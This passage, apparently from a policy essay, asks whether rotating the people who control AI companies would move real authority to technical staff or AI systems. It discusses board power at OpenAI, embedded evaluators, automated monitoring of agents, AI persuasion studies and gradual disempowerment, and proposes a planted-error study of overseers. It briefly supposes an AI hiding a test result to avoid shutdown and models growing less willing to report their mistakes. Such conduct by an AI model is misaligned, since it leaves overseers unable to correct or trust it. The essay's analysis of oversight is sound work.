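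The findings on legislative staff give little reason to expect that experts would take over. New directors might turn to the chief executive's closest aides instead of the researchers who understand the system best, just as new legislators in Ohio and Missouri turned to partisan staff. But besides advising, researchers at an AI company train and run the systems, as a prisons agency runs prisons, and they could gain freedom just because nobody asks them questions. Hardwick's survey suggested that state agencies may have gained freedom this way.

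Controllers also differ from legislators in ways that could make rotation more or less harmful. Some are already experts in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worked on AI for twelve years. A successor from another AI company would arrive knowing most of the science, but would still have to learn which colleagues' forecasts to trust and why the company had adopted its safeguards.

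Other controllers come from different fields. Anthropic's trustees include the economist Ben Bernanke, and its directors include Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic valued Narasimhan's experience bringing new medicines to patients in a heavily regulated industry. Controllers like these may depend on staff for technical knowledge however long they serve, so rotating them might not increase that dependence much. But they may need longer than an AI researcher to learn which questions to ask.

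The effects of rotation are less predictable in a small group. When a legislature of 150 people loses a third of its members, some of the remaining 100 will probably understand the budget. A five-member trust could lose its only security expert when one member leaves. But a company can choose five people more carefully than voters can choose 150, and can spend more time briefing each of them.

It also matters who picks the replacements, because the public doesn't elect controllers. Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. The more often seats become vacant, the more often insiders can influence who will oversee them. A strict limit would also remove one reason to work hard, the hope of reappointment. State legislators did less in their last permitted term, but controllers might not, because they don't have to win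 over voters and may care more about their reputations.

The largest difference between AI and state legislatures may be how quickly knowledge goes out of date. Amodei argues that studying AI models before they could act on their own, in order to prevent harm from today's models, would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. A person controlling AI who had mastered the technology of 2023 would therefore have much to relearn.

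Suppose a controller learns one unit of useful knowledge each year, and some of what she already knew goes out of date.

| Share of existing knowledge lost each year | Knowledge after 2 years | Knowledge after 8 years | Two-year controller's knowledge as a share of the eight-year controller's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 5.7 | 33% |
| 60% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 84% |

A short term sacrifices a lot of useful expertise when knowledge lasts, as knowledge of a state's water law largely does. A controller gains little from staying longer if most of what she knows is obsolete within a year. But the reasons for a safeguard may stay relevant through several generations of models, and so may her sense of which managers tell her bad news promptly.

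Technical staff also change jobs, so they may lack the long memories that made some state officials powerful. But much of their advantage comes from doing the work, so an engineer who joined six months ago may know more about the current model than a director who has served for ten years. Staff turnover makes it harder for a group of engineers to outlast a controller and pursue its own plan, but it doesn't close the knowledge gap between engineers and controllers.

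### When overseers depend on insiders

Events at OpenAI show that formal authority can give a board little real power. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of the employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites OpenAI as a warning against assuming that power in an AI company is distributed as it is on paper.

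The case supports only part of the argument against rotation. The board's complaint about information concerned the chief executive, which fits the finding on governors better than the idea that engineers would take over. The employees had power because they threatened to leave, not because the directors knew too little. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, so even an expert insider could not make the decision last.

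Governments can also learn of problems late. The Australian government did not hear until September 2026 about a June intrusion that OpenAI had known about since August. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, a Reuters report, describes another case, in which OpenAI's AI agents took over a German website and company officials kept the incident secret.

Long service would not have solved the Australian problem, because even a minister with ten years' experience can't act on an intrusion she hasn't heard of. Where controllers depend entirely on a company's own reports, rotating them may do little extra damage, because the veterans were poorly informed too (in the model, *E* was already low). Experience helps only when a controller sees some sign of trouble and has to decide whether to look further.

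Legal rights to information are similarly weak if the people who hold them don't know what to request. Anthropic's trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. A new trustee on a one-year term may not know what to request. New legislators in California had the same trouble when they questioned the wrong officials at hearings.

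### Outside evaluators and auditors

Independent experts could tell a new controller what she would otherwise have to learn from the staff. In the model, if a newcomer is informed 30 per cent of the time and an outside evaluator can inform her in 57 per cent of the remaining cases, she would be informed about 70 per cent of the time, as the veteran was. The staff's chance of deciding would then fall from 63 per cent back to 27 per cent. This works only if the evaluator has sources other than the same staff.

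In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that AI companies give teams of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators this access.

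Anthropic's outside evaluators had started work by mid-October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's findings but cannot veto them, and METR may challenge the redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

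According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the independent evaluators are there to narrow the gap between what the company knows about its models and what its overseers know. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The same gap also gives staff real authority over an inexperienced controller.

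Deep access to an AI model seems to matter when evaluating it. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. A team that could only question the model failed, while teams with access to its training data succeeded. An evaluator who sees only what the staff choose to show might similarly miss what a controller most needs to know.

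METR's small team may not be able to use all of its access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer and would struggle just to read its internal documents. Companies like his have an interest in more security testing, but his point about the team's size is reasonable. Krell added that large banks have whole teams of examiners, who rotate. Rotation makes it harder for examiners to become too friendly with the bank, but each new examiner has to learn from the bank's staff.

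Evaluators may not be fully independent either. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that the companies choose who reviews them. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish. An evaluator who hopes for more access or another contract has a reason not to offend the company.

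President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator and set up an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from both the auditor and the company's own teams, so a new director on it could compare two accounts of the same problem, much like the rulers Weber described, who heard from rival experts.

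The auditor's task is fairly narrow, though. Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor would assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A director could learn from the audit that an alarm works, but not whether the company should train a more dangerous model. She might still depend on the chief executive and the researchers who want to build the model for that decision.

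The accord is also voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A law could stop a company from removing its evaluators after an unwelcome report, but it would protect a new controller better if someone other than the company also chose the evaluators.

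## Whether rotating the people who control AI would empower the AI systems

A new controller who doesn't trust her staff, or has no time to question them, can ask an AI system instead. At a company that builds such systems, the system may have written much of the code she is asking about, and it can search the records of her predecessors' decisions. Rotation might then move real authority to the AI system as well as to the technical staff. The argument has four steps:

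1. Newcomers rely on whoever, or whatever, holds institutional memory.
2. AI systems increasingly hold that memory and do the work.
3. Controllers tend to accept advice that they can't check.
4. Longer-serving controllers would be better at checking it.

Evidence from state legislatures supports the first step fairly well, since many new members turned to partisan staff or lobbyists. The last step matters most for rotation, because if veterans accept an AI system's advice as readily as newcomers do, authority will move to the system no matter how long controllers serve.

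An AI system could influence a controller by giving her useful advice, by making errors that nobody notices, or by seeking influence for its own ends, for example by hiding a test result that would lead her to shut it down. The evidence from the states is relevant only to the first two, because new legislators could get both useful advice and unnoticed errors from people who knew more than they did. Lobbyists also wanted something from legislators, but everyone knew that. Studying legislatures can't show whether an AI system has aims of its own, because that depends on how its developers trained it.

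### What AI systems do and remember at one company

The most detailed figures come from *When AI builds itself*, which reports that as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's own codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This counts lines that went into production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. Ordinary software generated some of the remaining lines, so people wrote less than a fifth by hand. But the number of lines is a poor measure of control, because an engineer who asks for a faster search tool and reviews the result has decided what to build, even if she typed none of the code.

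Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on a scale developed by the non-profit Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. Claude either led or collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5.

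Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal documents. A model may overrate the work of a similar model, and written records may miss what people contributed in conversation. In an outside review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. The 26 per cent figure doesn't come from that survey, but it also needs an independent check.

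The ratings also suggest that AI systems can hold institutional memory. If Anthropic's models can work out from old messages who did what, they can probably tell a new director what her predecessors decided. Much of this memory is in the records rather than the model, so a later model can use it too. But a company's messages won't include a private conversation in which two executives agreed to delay a launch.

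Meanwhile, the people at the company may remember less. One Anthropic employee reported not having written any code for about five months, and another comment described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Employees used to ask one another for small favours, which created "a little mutual awareness", but now they ask Claude. Michigan legislators who hardly knew one another took more of their advice from a few prominent colleagues, and people at an AI company who no longer consult each other may similarly all consult the same system. The employees' comments are individual impressions and don't measure whether anyone has lost skill.

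AI systems also do some of the checking. Anthropic says reviewing code has become a bottleneck for its human staff, and an automated reviewer based on Claude now reads proposed changes first. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Something similar happens when Anthropic monitors its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reported that about 30,000 agents were at work on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. According to Mint, automated monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a person. If a new controller asks whether the agents behaved well last week, the answer will depend heavily on which 50 transcripts the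 software chose.

At Anthropic, AI systems clearly do much of the work, and they can probably search much of the company's institutional memory. The figures don't show that AI systems decide what the company does. In one experiment, Claude-powered agents designed every step of a research project on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

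### Whether people accept what AI systems tell them

The best recent evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

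The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written in their place, AI was still 4.1 points ahead. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate to a children's charity.

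The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and message length, the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. Their sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong.

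AI's persuasive advantage over humans was somewhat larger among people who knew less about an issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). This is only weak evidence that newcomers defer more, because AI was still much more persuasive than humans among the better-informed group, and the comparison was between people with different levels of knowledge about a policy, not between new and experienced officials.

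Controllers differ from these participants in several ways. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade, whereas a controller would normally ask for a fair summary. She would also be responsible for the result, and she could ask a colleague to check it. But she might consult the system every day, and repeated conversations could renew an effect that would otherwise fade. In the attitude experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world effects may depend on how often people talk to AI.

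The limit on speed and length also suggests a simple precaution. A controller could ask for a one-page briefing with a few claims, each linked to its source, and refuse to decide until someone had checked them. She would get less information but could test more of it.

Whether deference does harm depends on the quality of the advice. Anthropic tested its models' advice on 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

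Suppose a researcher makes a strong choice seven times in ten. Always following the model would improve on her decision in about a third of cases (0.3 × 64% + 0.7 × 20% = 33%). She would do much better to follow it only when she was about to make a mistake, but she would have to recognise those moments. An experienced researcher may be better at this than a newcomer, but the experiment doesn't show whether she is. It also covers choices about research tasks, not decisions about whether to train or release a model.

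### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

AI systems might gain authority even if the people who control them were never rotated and no system sought power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because voters and customers make them, and partly because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and staff the army. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the revenue, that need would shrink. The paper compares the result to states that are funded by oil and can be less responsive to their citizens.

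In Kulveit and colleagues' account, politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Oversight boards might still meet but struggle to control systems too complex for people to review, and they might need other AI systems to do the reviewing. This is close to the argument about rotation, although Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future and don't claim to have observed it.

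They also predict that long service would offer little protection. They expect competition to displace decision-makers who refuse to hand work over to AI, and a company faces the same competitors whether its chief executive has served for two years or twenty. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI will soon have, which would leave a veteran with fewer skilled people to ask when she doubted a system's advice. If they are right, fixed terms would make matters noticeably worse only if newcomers handed over work more readily than veterans did.

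A reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, quotes the passage about politicians and argues that the arrangement is fine if the AI is well aligned, meaning roughly that it is honest and acts in people's interests. An adviser more competent than the politician could give her more control over what happens. Truthful AI systems could also warn leaders that they were about to lose power, in time for them to act. The reply argues that a few people are more likely to keep power while everyone else loses it. It acknowledges that the danger is greater if AI systems are slightly misaligned, for instance because companies sell systems that flatter users and play down risks.

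The reply largely answers the worry about useful advice, but it doesn't settle whose interests the system serves. Suppose an AI company's chief executive approves the instructions for the system that briefs its trustees. The system could follow those instructions faithfully and still omit what the trustees most need to hear. Authority would appear to have moved to the AI system, but it would really have moved to the chief executive, much as power moved to governors in the states. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that companies could decide which positions their persuasive AI systems will and won't argue for.

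Leaders can keep their formal authority after losing real authority. British governments, for example, act in the name of a king who decides almost nothing. But the monarchy is a poor example of power slipping away without objection, because the change involved open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, and James II lost his throne.

Jedlička (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that would make the problem worse, such as economic pressure leading to political pressure, but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition. Rotation could be one source of opposition, because a new controller who hasn't spent years defending the company's decision to rely on a system may find that decision easier to reverse.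 But Jedlička relies on historical comparisons, which make resistance plausible without showing that it would succeed.

### How AI could help a newcomer

An AI system could also reduce the downsides of rotation by teaching new controllers what they need to know. The California legislator who thought she needed ten years to learn enough about water policy could have questioned such a system every evening, without owing a lobbyist a favour. In the economic model of authority, this would raise the chance that a newcomer is informed. It would probably help more with technical subjects and past decisions, such as why the company adopted a safeguard, than with people, such as which manager tends to hide delays.

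A new controller who feels well taught may still be wrong. In the persuasion experiments, people's sense that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with accurate ones. A good AI tutor would therefore have to show its sources, and the controller would have to read some of them.

Controllers can also test an AI system in ways that they can't test an official. A legislator who asked the head of the prisons agency the same question ten times would soon lose the agency head's goodwill. A controller can ask an AI system the same question ten times, starting a new conversation each time, and then ask it to argue against its own recommendation. She can also put the question to a rival company's system, or replace the original system altogether.

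AI models also change quickly. Anthropic's best model was Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview by April 2026. Officials in a state capitol can wait for a hostile legislator to leave, but an AI model would usually be replaced before the person controlling it left, even if that person served only a year or two.

However, replacing the model may not give new controllers independent advice. The new model may share training data with the previous one, and it will search the same company records. If those records contain the wrong reason for a safeguard, every model may repeat it to every new controller. A competitor's model would help more, but it may have learned from much of the same material, and the company might not let it read confidential files.

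Suppose two systems each give bad advice 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases (5% × 5%). If half of each system's errors come from a shared source, both will be wrong in about 2.6 per cent of cases, roughly ten times as often. A controller who assumed the errors were unrelated and trusted the systems whenever they agreed would miss far more errors than she expected.

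Similar problems arise if a whole board consults one system. Suppose five directors each make the right decision 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote will then be right 84 per cent of the time. If all five instead follow an AI system that is right 80 per cent of the time, the board's accuracy falls to 80 per cent, even though each director's accuracy has risen. Staggered terms wouldn't help, because veterans and newcomers would repeat the same advice. The board could avoid this by having directors write down their own views before they consult the system, or by giving them different sources.

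The company may also find it hard to replace a system it relies on for most of its code, just as new speakers in California kept staff they couldn't do without. But Weber's point about indispensability applies here too, because an indispensable AI system might still do exactly what its controllers want.

Replacing a model is least reassuring if the model has aims of its own and helps to build its successor. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build later ones, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. Rotating controllers could make this harder to notice, though it wouldn't cause it. A controller who had overseen four generations of models might see that each was slightly less likely than the last to report its own mistakes, while a newcomer who had seen only the latest might take its behaviour as normal.

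### Whether long service would help

Long service could make a controller better at spotting bad advice but less likely to look for it. In the four legislatures that Butcher studied, members with more experience relied less on state agencies. AI users, by contrast, seem to rely on AI more as they gain experience, in at least one respect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used the company's coding tool for longer were more likely to let it run without approving each action.

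The experienced users may have become careless, but they may instead have learned which tasks the tool handles well, or watched the work and stepped in when something went wrong. People who trusted the tool from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it. And these users were directing a coding tool themselves, whereas a company director would be overseeing other people's use of it. Still, the finding makes it unsafe to assume that experience always leads people to check more.

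These invented figures show how trust could cancel the benefit of knowledge:

| | Newcomer | Veteran who stays wary | Veteran who trusts the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations she checks | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Errors she spots when she checks | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Errors she catches overall | 24% | 48% | 18% |

When the trusting veteran checks the AI system's advice, she spots twice as many errors as the newcomer, but she catches fewer overall because she checks less often. Rotation could therefore reduce an AI system's influence if most veterans are like her, but it would increase that influence if most stay wary. A company might also keep a veteran's knowledge while disrupting her habits, for example by changing the system she consults or requiring her to check a random sample of its advice.

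### A test with planted errors

Researchers could find out which kind of veteran is more common by planting errors in AI recommendations and recording who catches them. The participants could be company directors, auditors, regulators and senior managers, since few people oversee AI companies. Each participant would make simulated decisions, such as whether to approve a new model's release, using an AI system's recommendations and a file of supporting records.

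Comparing new and experienced overseers would be a useful start, but it wouldn't separate the effect of knowing the subject from the effect of being familiar with the system. To separate the two, researchers could recruit some people who know the subject and some who don't, and pick half of each group at random to work with the system for several weeks before the test, while it gave good advice. If familiarity makes people trust the system too much, those who had worked with it should check its advice less and miss more errors.

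Some planted errors should be statements that the records contradict. Others should be harder to find, such as a missing option or an outdated reason for a safeguard. Most of the recommendations should be sound, and researchers should also count how often overseers reject good advice. Otherwise an overseer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

The study wouldn't need to be very large. If one group caught 30 per cent of the planted errors and another caught 45 per cent, researchers would need about 160 judgements per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If each person saw eight errors, that would be 20 people per group. But one person's answers tend to resemble each other, and allowing for a modest correlation of 0.1 between them raises the requirement to about 34 people per group.

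Two additions would make the results more useful for deciding about fixed terms. First, researchers could tell some participants that the same recommendations came from a human adviser, which would show whether people treat AI advice differently or just miss errors in unfamiliar material. Second, they could give some newcomers an AI tutor or a second system to consult. If those newcomers caught as many errors as the experienced overseers did, a company could rotate the people who control its AI with much less loss of oversight.

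People who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual. A company could get more realistic results by adding occasional errors to its controllers' ordinary briefings over several months. The controllers would give general consent beforehand, and the company would correct each error before anyone acted on it.
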